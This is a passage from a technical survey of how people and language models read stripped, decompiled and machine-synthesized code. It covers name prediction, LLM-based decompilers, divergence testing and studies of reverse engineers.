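The clearest case of harm came from the tree function, postorder. It takes three arguments: a tree, a function to call on each node, and some extra information to pass along. The researchers told readers this and asked them to say which argument was which. The two versions labeled the arguments as follows:

| Argument | Hex-Rays | DIRTY |
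|---|---|---|
| First: the tree | a1, a pointer | t, of type tree234 * |
| Second: the function to call | a2, a pointer to a function | e, of type void * |
| Third: the extra information | a3, a 64-bit number | cmp, of type cmpfn234 |

DIRTY's labels suit the code, which does involve a tree and a pointer to a function, but they are attached to the wrong arguments. "Cmp" is a common abbreviation for "compare", and cmpfn234 looks like the type of a comparison function, so the labels wrongly suggest that the third argument is the function. The type void *, a pointer to anything, wrongly suggests that the second is the extra information.

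The function's body contains the call `a2(a3, a1)` in the Hex-Rays version and `(e)(cmp, t)` in DIRTY's. The expression before the parentheses is the function being called, so the second argument (`a2` or `e`) must be the function pointer. Hex-Rays's program analysis had already given `a2` the right type, but DIRTY replaced it with an incorrect prediction.

Almost everyone who saw the plain version answered correctly, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's labels got it wrong (p = 0.011). When explaining their answers, readers who got it right said they had looked at how the code used each variable, and one wrote, "I ignored the types and looked at the use." Those who got it wrong had mostly relied on the labels. One explained that "the main giveaway is the naming".

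This was one question of eight, so it can't show how often such errors happen. But the pattern was similar across the whole experiment, where readers who answered wrongly rated DIRTY's types as more helpful than readers who answered correctly did (p = 0.025). Ratings of variable names had no significant relation to correctness.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether labels closer to the originals led to better answers. On most measures of similarity, closer labels were associated with slower answers, and the results for correctness were mixed. The study compared only four functions, so this is only weak evidence against the measures.

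### People reading source code without names

Readers in the DIRTY experiment had to cope with other damage from decompilation as well as the labels. Experiments on ordinary source code can isolate the effect of names, because researchers can change the names and leave everything else alone. These experiments are therefore the closest available model for reading synthesized code, whose structure is intact.

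Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, gave nine professional developers six short functions from widely used Java libraries, with the function names hidden, and asked what each one did. Some developers saw the original variable names from the start. The others began with single letters (a, b, c) and received the real names in two stages, so their times probably understate how long the task would take without them.

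| Function | Original names | Single letters at first |
|---|---|---|
| reverse | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
| indexOfAny | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| substringsBetween | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |
| repeat | 3.5–6.5 minutes | 5–11 minutes |
| replaceChars | 4.5–10 minutes; two of four wrong | 8–12 minutes; all correct |
| abbreviateMiddle | one wrong, one gave up after 21 minutes | similar times; all correct |

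Names saved a great deal of time on the first three functions. For reverse, which reverses part of an array, every developer who began with letters instead of names needed to see the argument names to reach the right answer. They had also all missed that the range stops just before its end index. A "−1" in the code shows this, but they accounted for it only after seeing the name endIndexExclusive.

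The last two functions show the opposite effect. In replaceChars, two arguments named searchChars and replaceChars led developers to assume that the function swaps one piece of text for another, when it actually replaces individual characters, each with its own counterpart. In abbreviateMiddle, a variable called targetSting (a misspelling of "targetString") holds a number. Avidan and Feitelson had not chosen these functions for their bad names, and only noticed the problem when the original names misled developers. The numbers are small, but the developers who started with letters had to work out what the code did before they had any names to rely on.

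In a later experiment, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) tested missing and misleading names separately. Fifty computer science students predicted the output of short functions. They were right slightly more often with the original names (40.5%) than with meaningless names (38.7%) or misleading ones (38.0%). The least experienced students scored about eight points lower with either kind of replacement, while the most experienced scored highest with misleading names, though the groups were small. Names probably matter less in this task than in Avidan and Feitelson's, because a reader can predict an output by following the steps without knowing what the function is for.

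### Language models reading renamed code

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen gave the same functions to seven small open language models. Only two were right more than a quarter of the time on the original code. The better one, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, was right 63.8% of the time with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading names. The other was right 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2% of the time, respectively. For these two models, meaningless names barely changed accuracy, while misleading names lowered it by 11 to 12 points.

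The result is different when a model has to explain what code is for. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked four larger models to summarize Python code before and after replacing its names with placeholders. GPT-4o, one of the four, graded every summary out of 100 against a reference. For ordinary classes (groups of related functions and data), replacing the names lowered GPT-4o's own average from 87.3 to 58.7 and the other three models' averages by between 11 and 20 points. When GPT-4o summarized a class that implemented Minesweeper, it identified the game and described how to win from the version with the original names, but with placeholders it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game.

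On solutions to programming-contest problems, by contrast, GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1, and no model lost more than six points. The original names in such code are mostly single letters, and the programs tend to use standard methods that a model can recognize from their steps. This agrees with the distinction Biggerstaff and colleagues drew between known algorithms and custom functions.

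Removing names also affected how well models predicted what code returns, a task that shouldn't need names. On the more complicated classes, three of the four models lost four to six points when plain placeholders replaced the names, and the fourth improved slightly. Names made of long runs of similar characters, which are hard to tell apart, lowered scores more. One model, DeepSeek V3, dropped from 90.0% to 69.3%. A synthesized library with hundreds of functions called fn_41, fn_42, fn_43 and so on might cause a milder version of this problem.

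Part of the explanation may be that names prompt models to recall code from their training data. Le, Pham and colleagues changed the inputs to some of the contest problems so that the correct outputs changed too. Llama 4 Maverick still gave the old output in nine cases with the original names and in three with misleading names. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a model that saw a function named binomialCoefficient and calculated the answer from the textbook formula instead of following the code, a shortcut that works well as long as the name is accurate.

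When a name is wrong, models tend to follow it. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) took the names from one piece of code and put them into an unrelated piece. The models' descriptions shifted toward what the borrowed names suggested, and neither different prompts nor further training removed the effect. The effect was smaller when models had to identify a variable's type and could do so from nearby code. The study used models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and newer ones may be less affected.

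However, at least one newer model still kept false names. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) planted false names, such as "attraction" for a force that pushes objects apart, in two JavaScript programs. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected such names when the code was readable. When the code was also obfuscated (deliberately made hard to read), the model kept false names in every standard run. In 15 of 17 runs on one program, it did so while describing the real operation correctly in a comment. Telling it to check each name against the mathematics made no difference, but asking it to write a fresh version of the program removed most of the false names. The study has one author and covers two programs, and the author scored the comments knowing which names were false, but it suggests that a model can work out what code does and still keep a wrong name for it.

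### Names that don't depend on the variables

Asjad tested where a language model's names come from, using 25 textbook functions and 20 new ones written too recently for any released model to have seen them. Asjad compiled and stripped the functions, decompiled them with Ghidra, and had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the output, including the names. On the new functions, the model's names scored 0.309 for closeness in meaning to the originals, compared with 0.237 for names it had produced for other functions and 0.435 for accepted synonyms. The model therefore recovered some of the original meaning, scoring about a third of the way from chance to a good synonym.

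Asjad then used a script to replace each occurrence of a placeholder, such as local_c, with a placeholder picked at random from the same function. A loop might now set one variable to zero, test a second and increase a third, so nobody could follow a value from one line to the next. The model's average score hardly changed, though its names should have become much worse if it had been working them out from how values move through the code. The average score for Gemini 3.6 Flash also hardly changed.

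For a function that counts vowels, Sonnet 5 originally chose the names str_ptr, vowelCount, index and currentChar. Given the scrambled version, it produced str, vowel_count, index and current_char. Another language model judged the results about as readable as before, so a reader would see no sign in the output that the input had become nonsense.

The model may recognize a familiar kind of function and supply the names that usually go with it. It could also guess from the operations, constants and loops, which the scrambling left in place. For example, it could guess "count" from a "+ 1" inside a loop. Asjad's data can't separate these explanations or rule out a small effect. In both explanations, the names come from the general look of the function and hardly at all from tracing what each variable does. A predictor that works this way could easily make DIRTY's mistake with postorder, where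 the names suited the function but not the arguments.

### Functions that no person wrote

All of these results come from code that people wrote, so applying them to synthesized code involves some guesswork. Name prediction works because programmers tend to write a separate function for a task they already have a word for, and other programmers write much the same function and use much the same word. A system that learns a library creates functions only to reduce code length, whether or not there is a word for what they do.

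Some learned functions match ones that people write. DreamCoder's function for filtering a list is an example, and a predictor would probably name it correctly. But a learned library function may instead contain half of a familiar operation, or the end of one and the beginning of another, because those steps happened to occur together in several solutions. No programmer ever named such a function. A predictor would still give it a name, most likely that of the most similar function people do write, and the name would look as reliable as a correct one. REBench scores collapsed when the decompiler changed, which suggests that even a modest difference from the training data can make a predictor fail.

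DIRTY borrowed a type in this way for the function that joins file paths. The function's first argument is a buffer, a plain block of text, but DIRTY gave it the type SSL, which belongs to software for encrypted connections.

Synthesized functions also have no original names, so researchers can't score a predicted name by its similarity to the original. This may be a small loss, because similarity is a weak measure. Researchers can still test whether readers answer questions about the code better with the names than without them, as Yang and colleagues did. For the names in LILO's library, the closest result to such a test is the earlier finding that they helped a language model solve string-editing tasks but not graphics tasks.

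A wrong name does more damage in a learned library than in a single function, because a reader who misunderstands f17 carries the mistake into every function that calls it. But if the proposed name is count_greater, anyone can check it by running f17 on a few lists. The results will show whether the function counts the items above a given number, and whether it also counts items equal to that number. The name count_flood_days would pass the same tests, but running the function could never show whether the numbers were river levels.

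## Rewriting decompiled code with language models and testing the result

Language models can also rewrite a whole function as ordinary C, replacing offsets with record fields and gotos with loops. The result is often much easier to read than pseudocode. However, while a wrong name can mislead a reader without changing the code's behavior, a mistake in rewriting can change what the code does, and readers can't see where this has happened from the clean C alone.

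### Starting from assembly or from pseudocode

Decompilers based on language models follow two main designs. An end-to-end model translates a function's assembly code into C. A refinement model improves the pseudocode produced by Ghidra or Hex-Rays.

In *LLM4Decompile*, Tan, Luo and colleagues (2024) built both kinds from the same open code model. They compiled C functions from ExeBench, a large public collection, at four levels of optimization and trained the models to reproduce the source. They then translated 164 short programming problems into C and counted how many decompiled solutions compiled and passed each problem's tests. At 6.7 billion parameters, the end-to-end model succeeded on 45.4% of the problems and the refinement model on 52.7%, despite training on far less data. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, succeeded on 16.0% when given assembly and 35.2% when given Ghidra's pseudocode.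 The end-to-end model did worse on code from real projects, succeeding on only 18.0% of ExeBench's test functions.

More recent comparisons found a larger advantage for refinement. Liu and colleagues tested one general-purpose model, GLM-5.2, on both tasks, using 291 functions from GitHub. Its code agreed with the original on every test input for 28% of the functions when it worked from assembly, and for 71% when it refined Hex-Rays pseudocode. Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?*, found a similar gap with the open model Gemma 4. On 50 functions compiled at two optimization levels, about 25% of its versions passed their tests when it read assembly, and 47% when it read pseudocode. A refinement model starts with code in which a conventional decompiler has already recovered the control flow and some of the data layout. Pseudocode also looks much the same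 across processors, while assembly does not.

### What the models are trained to produce

LLM4Decompile learns by predicting the programmer's source code one token (a word or symbol) at a time. If *x* is the assembly or pseudocode and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the source, training minimizes

−Σₜ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

so the model does best by giving each token of the original text a high probability. This rewards resemblance to the source, and treats all tokens alike. In the flood function, a model that writes `>=` instead of `>` gets one token wrong and counts the wrong days. A model that writes "total" instead of "count" gets several tokens wrong and does no harm at all.

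*SK2Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits the task between two models. The first turns pseudocode into source code with numbered placeholders for the names of functions, types, fields and variables. The second replaces the placeholders with meaningful names. Tan, Li and colleagues argue that once the structure is clean, the original pseudocode adds almost nothing useful for naming, so the second model doesn't need to see it.

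Both models first learn to predict tokens, and then train further by reinforcement learning, which scores whole outputs. The first model's score is

- 0 if its code does not compile
- 1 + |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G* ∪ *R*| if it does

where *G* is the set of placeholders in the generated code and *R* is the set in the correct version. The fraction is 1 when the two sets are identical, so the highest possible score is 2. The second model earns more for names that are closer in meaning to the programmer's. As Liu and colleagues point out, neither score depends on what the code does when it runs.

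Pass rates from different studies are hard to compare. Tan, Li and colleagues report that SK2Decompile's output passes the tests for about 70% of the short programming problems, but Liu and colleagues measured 50% on their version of the same collection. Scores for Ghidra's unaided output vary even more, from 20% in the LLM4Decompile experiments to 81% in those of Liu and colleagues. The differences are probably due in part to how much help the testers give the compiler. Hu, Wang and Leach (2026), in *Revisiting Re-executability*, found that only 11% of Ghidra's functions in one collection, and 19% in another, compiled exactly as printed. Before repairing the code, they supply definitions for Ghidra's placeholder types, such as undefined4.

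### Repairing code with compiler and test feedback

A model can often correct its own code when given feedback on the errors. In a repair loop, a script compiles the code, runs it on test inputs and sends any compiler errors or wrong results back to the model, which tries again. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) gives an example in which a function should return "None" for an empty input, but the model's first version returned "00000000". Given the input and both outputs, the model added the missing branch.

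Agent4Decompile, another system from 2026, uses a general-purpose model in three roles: repairing syntax, repairing compilation errors and repairing wrong results on the supplied tests. Compiler errors are useful even without test results. In experiments by Kohli and colleagues, a single round of compiler feedback raised Gemma 4's pass rate from 47% to 59%, which suggests that a good deal of code with correct logic had failed only because it didn't compile.

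Loops can also repair whole programs. In *Recompilation Is Not Enough* (2026), 91 of 104 Coreutils programs compiled again after repair and passed a set of basic tests. Most loops rely on supplied tests, which an analyst with an unfamiliar binary may not have. The system in *CHISEL-ing Back Source Code with AI-enabled Iterative Recovery* (2026) instead generates inputs and compares the repaired code with the original binary.

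### The effects of stripping and optimization

In October 2026, Kohli and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far. They compiled 500 C functions for nine types of processor at five optimization settings, with and without symbols such as function names, which gave 45,000 samples. They ran each sample through eight decompilation methods. Methods without their own trained model, including Agent4Decompile, all used the same version of Gemma 4. FidelityGPT looks for distortions in pseudocode and corrects them. DeGPT works in small steps to simplify pseudocode, change names and add comments.

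The table shows the share of functions that passed their tests and a readability score. The score is calculated from 31 features of the code, minus the same calculation for the decompiler's pseudocode, so a positive number means the rewrite was easier to read than the pseudocode.

| Method | Tests passed: no optimization | Tests passed: heaviest optimization | Tests passed: with symbols | Tests passed: stripped | Readability: with symbols | Readability: stripped |
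|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 64% | 54% | 59% | 58% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | 42% | 32% | 35% | 35% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| SK2Decompile | 42% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| DeGPT | 30% | 22% | 24% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| LLM4Decompile, from pseudocode | 32% | 25% | 29% | 23% | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| LLM4Decompile, from assembly | 7% | 4% | 6% | 4% | −0.38 | −0.57 |

Heavy optimization reduced every method's pass rate, typically by about a quarter. Stripping had almost no effect on the pass rates of the first four methods. Any harm it did was mainly to readability, and LLM4Decompile lost nearly all its advantage over plain pseudocode. This fits the earlier sections, since optimization changes the computation while stripping only removes labels. However, readability was scored without checking names against the source, so a function full of plausible but wrong names could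 still score well.

Agent4Decompile passed the most tests but barely improved readability. Kohli and colleagues saw the same effect in their own repair experiments, where the model added defensive code to satisfy the compiler. Every method did worse on the small processors common in household devices, where Agent4Decompile's pass rate was about 41%. Models were also better at writing code that compiled than at recovering the right arguments and return type, and a function with the wrong arguments can't replace the original.

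### A rewrite that passed ten tests out of ten

All these pass rates depend on fixed tests. Liu and colleagues use an ExeBench function called decode6 to show how little such tests may establish. The function converts a position number into a column *x* and a row *y* on a grid. It divides the grid into vertical bands six columns wide, with the remaining columns in the last band. Positions fill each band before moving to the next.

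This example uses position 100 on a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high. The grid has two bands of six columns and a last band of four. Every division drops the remainder, and "mod" gives the remainder.

| Step | Original | SK2Decompile's version |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in a full band | 8 × 6 = 48 | 8 × 6 = 48 |
| Full bands before position 100 | 100 / 48 = 2 | 100 / 48 = 2 |
| Number of the last band, counting from 0 | (16 − 4) / 6 = 2 | (16 − 4) / 6 = 2 |
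| Width of the last band | 16 − 2 × 6 = 4 | 16 − 2 × 6 = 4 |
| Positions in earlier bands | 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 | 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 |
| Position within the last band | 100 − 96 = 4 | 100 − 64 = 36 |
| Column *x* | 2 × 6 + (4 mod 4) = 12 | 2 × 4 + (36 mod 4) = 8 |
| Row *y* | 7 − 4 / 4 = 6 | 7 − 36 / 4 = −2 |

The original returns (12, 6) and the rewrite returns (8, −2), a row that doesn't exist. The original stores the spacing between bands, which is always 6, separately from the width of the current band, which can change. SK2Decompile put both in one variable, so once that variable changes from 6 to 4, every later step that needs the spacing uses the wrong number.

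The error appears only in the last band, which none of the ten supplied tests reaches. The shared variable stays at 6 in every other band, so the rewrite passed all ten. It agreed with the original on 70 of 100 automatically generated inputs. The training score would hardly have revealed the problem either. If SK2Decompile's first model produced the same structure as the final output, with one variable fewer than the source, the formula above gives about 1.9 out of 2. A correct rewrite with the same number of variables would get the same score.

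LLM4Decompile's version of decode6 also passed all ten tests but agreed with the original on only 66 of the 100 generated inputs. The original uses division to check whether a position is in the last band, while the rewrite uses multiplication, which is equivalent unless the product overflows. On a grid ten billion columns wide and a billion rows high, the product is too large for 64 bits and wraps around to a negative number, so the rewrite puts position 0 in the last band. This error is less serious than the one on a 16-by-8 grid, which is an ordinary size, because nobody is likely to need a grid this large. Ghidra's and Hex-Rays's versions agreed with the original on all 100 inputs.

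### Testing the rewrites on new inputs

Liu and colleagues built a system called Decompile-Diverge to find such errors automatically. For each function, it writes a driver, a small program that turns a file of bytes into arguments and calls the function. A fuzzer produces many inputs, guided by which parts of the original code they reach. The system runs the rewritten function on the same inputs and compares its return value, the bytes it wrote and the global variables it changed with the original's. It also checks for crashes and endless loops. Memory addresses can differ harmlessly between two builds, so the comparison ignores them.

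The researchers tested 3,089 functions: 2,511 from four collections that developers of language-model decompilers use, 291 from libraries on GitHub, and 287 with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The generated inputs reached 82% of the branches in the average GitHub function and 74% in the average vulnerable one.

The researchers compared plain Ghidra and Hex-Rays with eight language-model systems. LLM4Decompile, SK2Decompile, Idioms and DeGPT refine pseudocode, while AutoDecompiler, Nova and SLaDe work from assembly. GLM-5.2, which has no special training for decompilation, did both. They replaced DeGPT's outdated language model with Qwen3.6 and called the result DeGPT-Qwen.

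Three of the older collections come with tests. Across them, 12,133 outputs passed every supplied test, but 4.9% of these behaved differently from the original on at least one generated input. In 77% of these cases, the code returned or stored something different without crashing. Nova had the highest rate of passing outputs that behaved differently, at 13% on the short programming problems.

The systems differed much more on the GitHub functions, which had no supplied tests. The last column of this table covers the vulnerable functions, discussed below.

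| System | Compiles | Agrees on every input | Behaves differently | Known crash disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% | 1% | 0% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% | 3% | 1% |
| LLM4Decompile, refining Ghidra | 90% | 62% | 28% | 9% |
| SK2Decompile, refining Hex-Rays | 41% | 32% | 9% | 2% |
| GLM-5.2, refining Hex-Rays | 80% | 71% | 9% | 3% |
| DeGPT-Qwen, refining Ghidra | 74% | 69% | 5% | 0% |
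| GLM-5.2, from assembly | 41% | 28% | 13% | 4% |
| Nova, from assembly | 11% | 3% | 8% | 2% |

Idioms, AutoDecompiler and SLaDe produced code that compiled for fewer than 10% of these functions.

LLM4Decompile raised the share of functions that compile, the usual standard, from Ghidra's 75% to 90%. But the share that also behaved correctly fell from 74% to 62%. LLM4Decompile produced a matching version of 42 functions for which Ghidra had none, usually because Ghidra's pseudocode would not compile. But it failed on 77 that Ghidra had right, and the difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.002). LLM4Decompile introduced most of its errors itself, since Ghidra's version was also wrong in only five of the functions it got wrong.

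SK2Decompile was trained with a reward for code that compiles, yet its rewrites built half as often as Hex-Rays's output. The older collections contain mostly short functions with simple arguments, while library code uses record types defined elsewhere in the project. SK2Decompile often wrote code that depended on missing types or fields.

Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off by a different method in *DecompileBench*, an earlier benchmark of 23,400 functions from 130 real programs. They put each decompiled function back into its program, ran the program on stored inputs, and checked whether every branch went each way as often as it did with the original function. A language model judged the output of language-model decompilers easier to understand than that of commercial tools, but the language-model decompilers' functional correctness was 52.2% lower. The best of them,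 GPT-4o refining Hex-Rays output, preserved the branch counts for 34.6% of functions, compared with 41.7% for Hex-Rays alone.

Counting branches in a whole program can reveal side effects that tests of a single function miss, but it can also miss wrong values. On the grid above, SK2Decompile's decode6 takes the same branches as the original, so the counts would differ only if its wrong coordinates changed the path taken elsewhere in the program.

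### Invented fields and missing vulnerabilities

Liu and colleagues traced much of the divergence to the models' replacements for the decompiler's placeholders. To turn an access to offset 40 of an unknown record into ordinary C, a model has to supply a field name, and often a whole record type, neither of which is in the binary. LLM4Decompile replaced 98% of Ghidra's visible placeholders.

The researchers counted a field, type or called function as introduced if its name appeared in neither the pseudocode nor the source. On GitHub, 53% of the compiled outputs with an introduced name behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without one. The gap remained when they compared functions of similar length.

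These figures don't prove that the inventions caused the errors, because complicated functions give a model more opportunities for both. In a sample the researchers inspected by hand, only 12% of the introduced names referred to things that didn't exist. Most of the others were new names for real things. A typical case was a call to a standard library function in place of the project's own wrapper. Such a substitution may be harmless, or it may drop a check that the wrapper performs.

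Tests on 287 functions with known vulnerabilities show what this could mean for security. Each function came with an input that crashes the original. LLM4Decompile's output compiled for 183 of them, but in 25 of those the input no longer caused a crash. The same happened in 11 of 66 for GLM-5.2, which worked from assembly. The crash disappeared in three functions with Hex-Rays's output and in none with Ghidra's own output.

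A model rewriting decompiled code can accidentally remove a vulnerability from it by changing an integer's size, altering a constant or adding a check. For example, if a function copies text without checking its length, a model that has learned from many functions with such a check may add one. The new version is better code but misrepresents the binary, which still lacks the check. An analyst who searched only the rewritten version would miss the vulnerability.

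Repair loops can introduce the same problem by design. Some run a sanitizer, a tool that reports misuse of memory, and tell the model to fix whatever the sanitizer reports. *CHISEL-ing Back Source Code with AI-enabled Iterative Recovery* criticizes this as unfaithful because the loop repairs the copy but not the original.

### Small edits instead of a full rewrite

DeGPT-Qwen edits the pseudocode in place. On the GitHub functions, its output behaved differently in 5% of cases, compared with 28% for LLM4Decompile, and it preserved every crash in the vulnerable functions. According to Kohli and colleagues, DeGPT gives a model three roles. In the first, the model decides whether to simplify the structure, rename variables or add comments. In the second, it proposes the edits. In the third, it checks whether each edit preserves the meaning of that piece of code, then accepts or rejects it.

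DeGPT-Qwen's cautious editing leaves many of the flaws in Ghidra's output. It removed only 16% of Ghidra's placeholders, and its output compiled no more often than Ghidra's. It also introduced errors in ten GitHub functions that Ghidra had not gotten wrong. Liu and colleagues did not test how much each system's output helps a reader, so it isn't clear how much less an analyst would understand from DeGPT-Qwen's output than from that of a system that changes more. In the comparison by Kohli and colleagues, where DeGPT ran on a different language model, its readability score was almost as high as SK2Decompile's.

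The systems also use different language models, and Qwen3.6 is much newer than the model in LLM4Decompile. But GLM-5.2 is recent too, and it diverged more often than DeGPT-Qwen even when it refined pseudocode. The results probably depend on how much a system is allowed to change the code as well as on how good its model is.

### How far equivalence can be checked

No program can take any two pieces of code and always report correctly whether they behave the same. If one existed, it could be used to determine whether any program P eventually finishes. It would compare a program A, which runs P with its output hidden and then prints 1, with a program B, which just prints 1. A and B behave the same exactly when P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether any given program finishes.

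The proof rules out a method that works for every pair of programs, but many pairs are easy to settle. Real machines have finite memory, and a function such as decode6 always finishes, so someone could in principle compare the two versions on every input. But decode6 takes three 64-bit numbers, which gives 2¹⁹² combinations, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, too many to test. Researchers have to either check some of the inputs or use methods that reason about many at once.

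Fixed tests are quick and repeatable, but they cover only what somebody thought to include. Fuzzing generates far more inputs and often reaches neglected branches such as decode6's last band, but it can still miss an error that depends on one rare value. Liu and colleagues also found the reverse of the decode6 case, in which 1.2% of outputs failed a supplied test but agreed with the original on every generated input. Their fuzzer explores only the original function, so it isn't guided toward inputs that trigger a branch the model invented. Their rates of agreement are therefore upper limits, and their rates of divergence are lower limits.

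**Symbolic comparison** treats the inputs as unknowns. For each path through a function, it records the condition for taking that path and a formula for the result. A solver then takes one path from each version and looks for an input that satisfies both conditions but gives different results. For decode6, the solver would compare the two last-band formulas and could return (100, 16, 8) as a counterexample.

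Hu, Wang and Leach give an example of a bug that is hard to find with random inputs. A function should refuse any request that runs past the end of a buffer. The rewritten version adds the request's offset and length as 32-bit numbers and compares the total with the buffer's size. With an offset of 4,294,967,295 and a length of 1, the total wraps around to 0, so the rewrite accepts a request that the original refuses.

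The researchers had a language model repair Ghidra's output for 120 functions, each compiled in eight ways, until it passed ten supplied tests. They then compared how well symbolic comparison and fuzzing found remaining errors. Symbolic comparison found a difference in 4.5% of these versions and fuzzing found one in 2.4%, although the fuzzer had two minutes and the symbolic tool had one minute for each of the two binaries. The researchers ran every counterexample on both binaries to confirm the difference. The 4.5% is close to the 4.9% that Liu and colleagues found with different systems and functions. When the model received counterexamples along with the test results, the share of repaired versions with a confirmed error fell from 11.3% to 6.3%.

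The main difficulty is the number of paths. In the flood function, each day is either above flood level or not, so 30 days of readings produce over a billion paths. Hu, Wang and Leach set limits on time and paths, and for 56.5% of their tasks the comparison finished without finding a difference. Many of the others ran out of time. Even a finished comparison uses buffers of limited size and simplified models of library functions, and leaves out files, global variables and programs that do several things at once.

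A **proof** can cover every input. For two versions of the flood function, it would be enough to show that if their counts are equal before a pass through the loop, they are equal after it. That step covers lists of any length. Compiler researchers use a related method, called translation validation, to check individual compiler outputs against their inputs. Hu, Wang and Leach cite Alive2, which does this for the LLVM compiler within set bounds. Abusabha and Hwang list a 2020 paper on provably sound decompilation, but it covers only a subset of Intel machine code. The projects described in *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* avoid the need for such a proof by producing source that compiles to exactly the same bytes.

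### Rewriting synthesized code

The first of SK2Decompile's two models outputs structured code with numbered placeholders for names, and the second replaces the placeholders. A learned library has nearly the same form as this intermediate code, so a reader of synthesized code needs the second model. That model's training rewards names similar to those that programmers chose, which is the limitation described in the previous section.

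Rewriting f17 in Python can change what it returns, whereas adding a name or a comment can't. A rewrite also offers less benefit than it would for a binary, because f17's structure is already intact. The results for DeGPT-Qwen are another reason to prefer labels and small edits. A rewrite in a familiar language might still be worthwhile for a large library whose functions call each other many layers deep.

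A rewrite of synthesized code is easier to check than a rewrite of decompiled code. The function f17 has no side effects, so a test only needs to compare return values. If a model wrote `>=` where f17 has `>`, running both versions on the number 3 and the list [3, 4] would expose the error, because f17 returns 1 and the faulty rewrite returns 2.

Such a test can show only that the rewrite matches f17. The search accepted the programs that use f17 because they fit the examples, much as SK2Decompile's decode6 passed its ten supplied tests. When decode6 returned (8, −2), the researchers could run the original and see that the answer should have been (12, 6). A synthesized program has no original to run, so there may be no way to tell whether its answer is right on an input unlike the examples.

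## How people read an unnamed program, and what language models change

Even with predicted names and rewritten code, a reader still has to work out what the program does. Researchers have watched experienced reverse engineers do this and recorded which pieces of code they look at. A recent experiment measured how much language models help them.

### Overview, scanning and experiment

For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues interviewed 16 people with at least three years of reverse engineering experience. Each participant chose a program they had recently analyzed and repeated the analysis in their tools while sharing their screen. The original analyses had taken from several hours to weeks.

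The process had three phases, beginning with an overview. Fifteen of the 16 participants listed the pieces of text in the program and the system functions it calls, to find where the interesting code might be. Seven also ran the program. One of them wanted to know how a program checked for a paid license. He started the free version, saw a pop-up about its limited features, and searched the disassembled code for the words in the pop-up, expecting the check to be nearby.

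Readers then scan the functions that seem promising and form hypotheses about what each one does. They rely on experience to decide where to look, and use simple rules when experience doesn't help. One participant starts with the largest functions, and another ignores any function called from a hundred places because it is probably an error check.

In the third phase, readers test their hypotheses. Thirteen participants ran the program under chosen conditions, most of them in a debugger, which pauses a running program and shows the contents of its memory. Others compared the code with something they already understood. One thought a piece of malware used Blowfish, a published encryption method. He downloaded an open-source version and ran both programs on a file of zeros to see whether the malware used the standard method or a modified one. Nine people read code line by line, usually because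 it was short or the program was hard to run. The researchers saw nobody read more than 50 lines this way. The answers often raised new questions, so readers went back to scanning.

The participants were repeating work they had already finished, so they may have left out false starts. The study shows what experienced people do, but not which of their methods work best.

### Cues that survive stripping

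Scanning depends on what researchers call beacons, which are recognizable patterns that suggest what code does. Stripping leaves many of them in place because the program needs them to run. It has to keep the text it displays, the numbers it calculates with and, usually, the names of the functions it borrows from system libraries. Votipka and colleagues counted how many participants used each kind of cue:

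| Cue | People (of 16) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 15 | The words of a pop-up lead to the license check |
| Calls to system functions | 15 | GetProcAddress, which malware often uses to hide other calls |
| Control-flow patterns | 13 | A router program compares one value with a series of constants, probably to find out which product it is running on |
| Constants | 11 | A loop that fills in the numbers 0 to 51 suggests a deck of cards |
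| Variable names, where any remain | 11 | "Hold" in a card game suggests poker |
| The compiler's choice of instructions | 8 | Instructions that only save registers are safe to skip |
| Position in the program | 6 | A function that runs after the main one probably cleans up |

The two card-game examples come from one participant, who began reading a short function line by line because he saw nothing familiar in it. When he noticed the numbers 0 to 51, he guessed its purpose and stopped reading.

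The function that counts flood days has no such constant, only 0, 1 and 4, which appear in many other functions. But the function that calls it might print the text "Days above flood level", and a reader who saw that text next to a call to sub_401136 could guess what sub_401136 counts. The evidence for a custom function's purpose is often elsewhere in the program.

Such cues work because programmers have habits. One participant also used those habits to catch decompiler mistakes. When Hex-Rays showed him an infinite loop that made no sense, he assumed the decompiler was wrong because "in programming, no one does anything all that odd".

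### What experts leave unread

For *RE-Mind* (2022), Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues recorded 72 people working on two small stripped programs, for a total of 272 hours. Participants had to find the input that makes each program print "Success!!". They read assembly code on a website, with no decompiler and no way to run the programs. The website blurred every basic block except the one under the mouse pointer, so the researchers knew which block each person was looking at and for how long. Of the 155 blocks in the two programs, 94 mattered for the solution.

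| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for both programs | 92 minutes | 340 minutes |
| Average number of visits to blocks | 1,368 | 4,326 |
| Blocks never opened (median) | 24 | 6 |
| Blocks dismissed after a single look of under two seconds | 22% | 7% |

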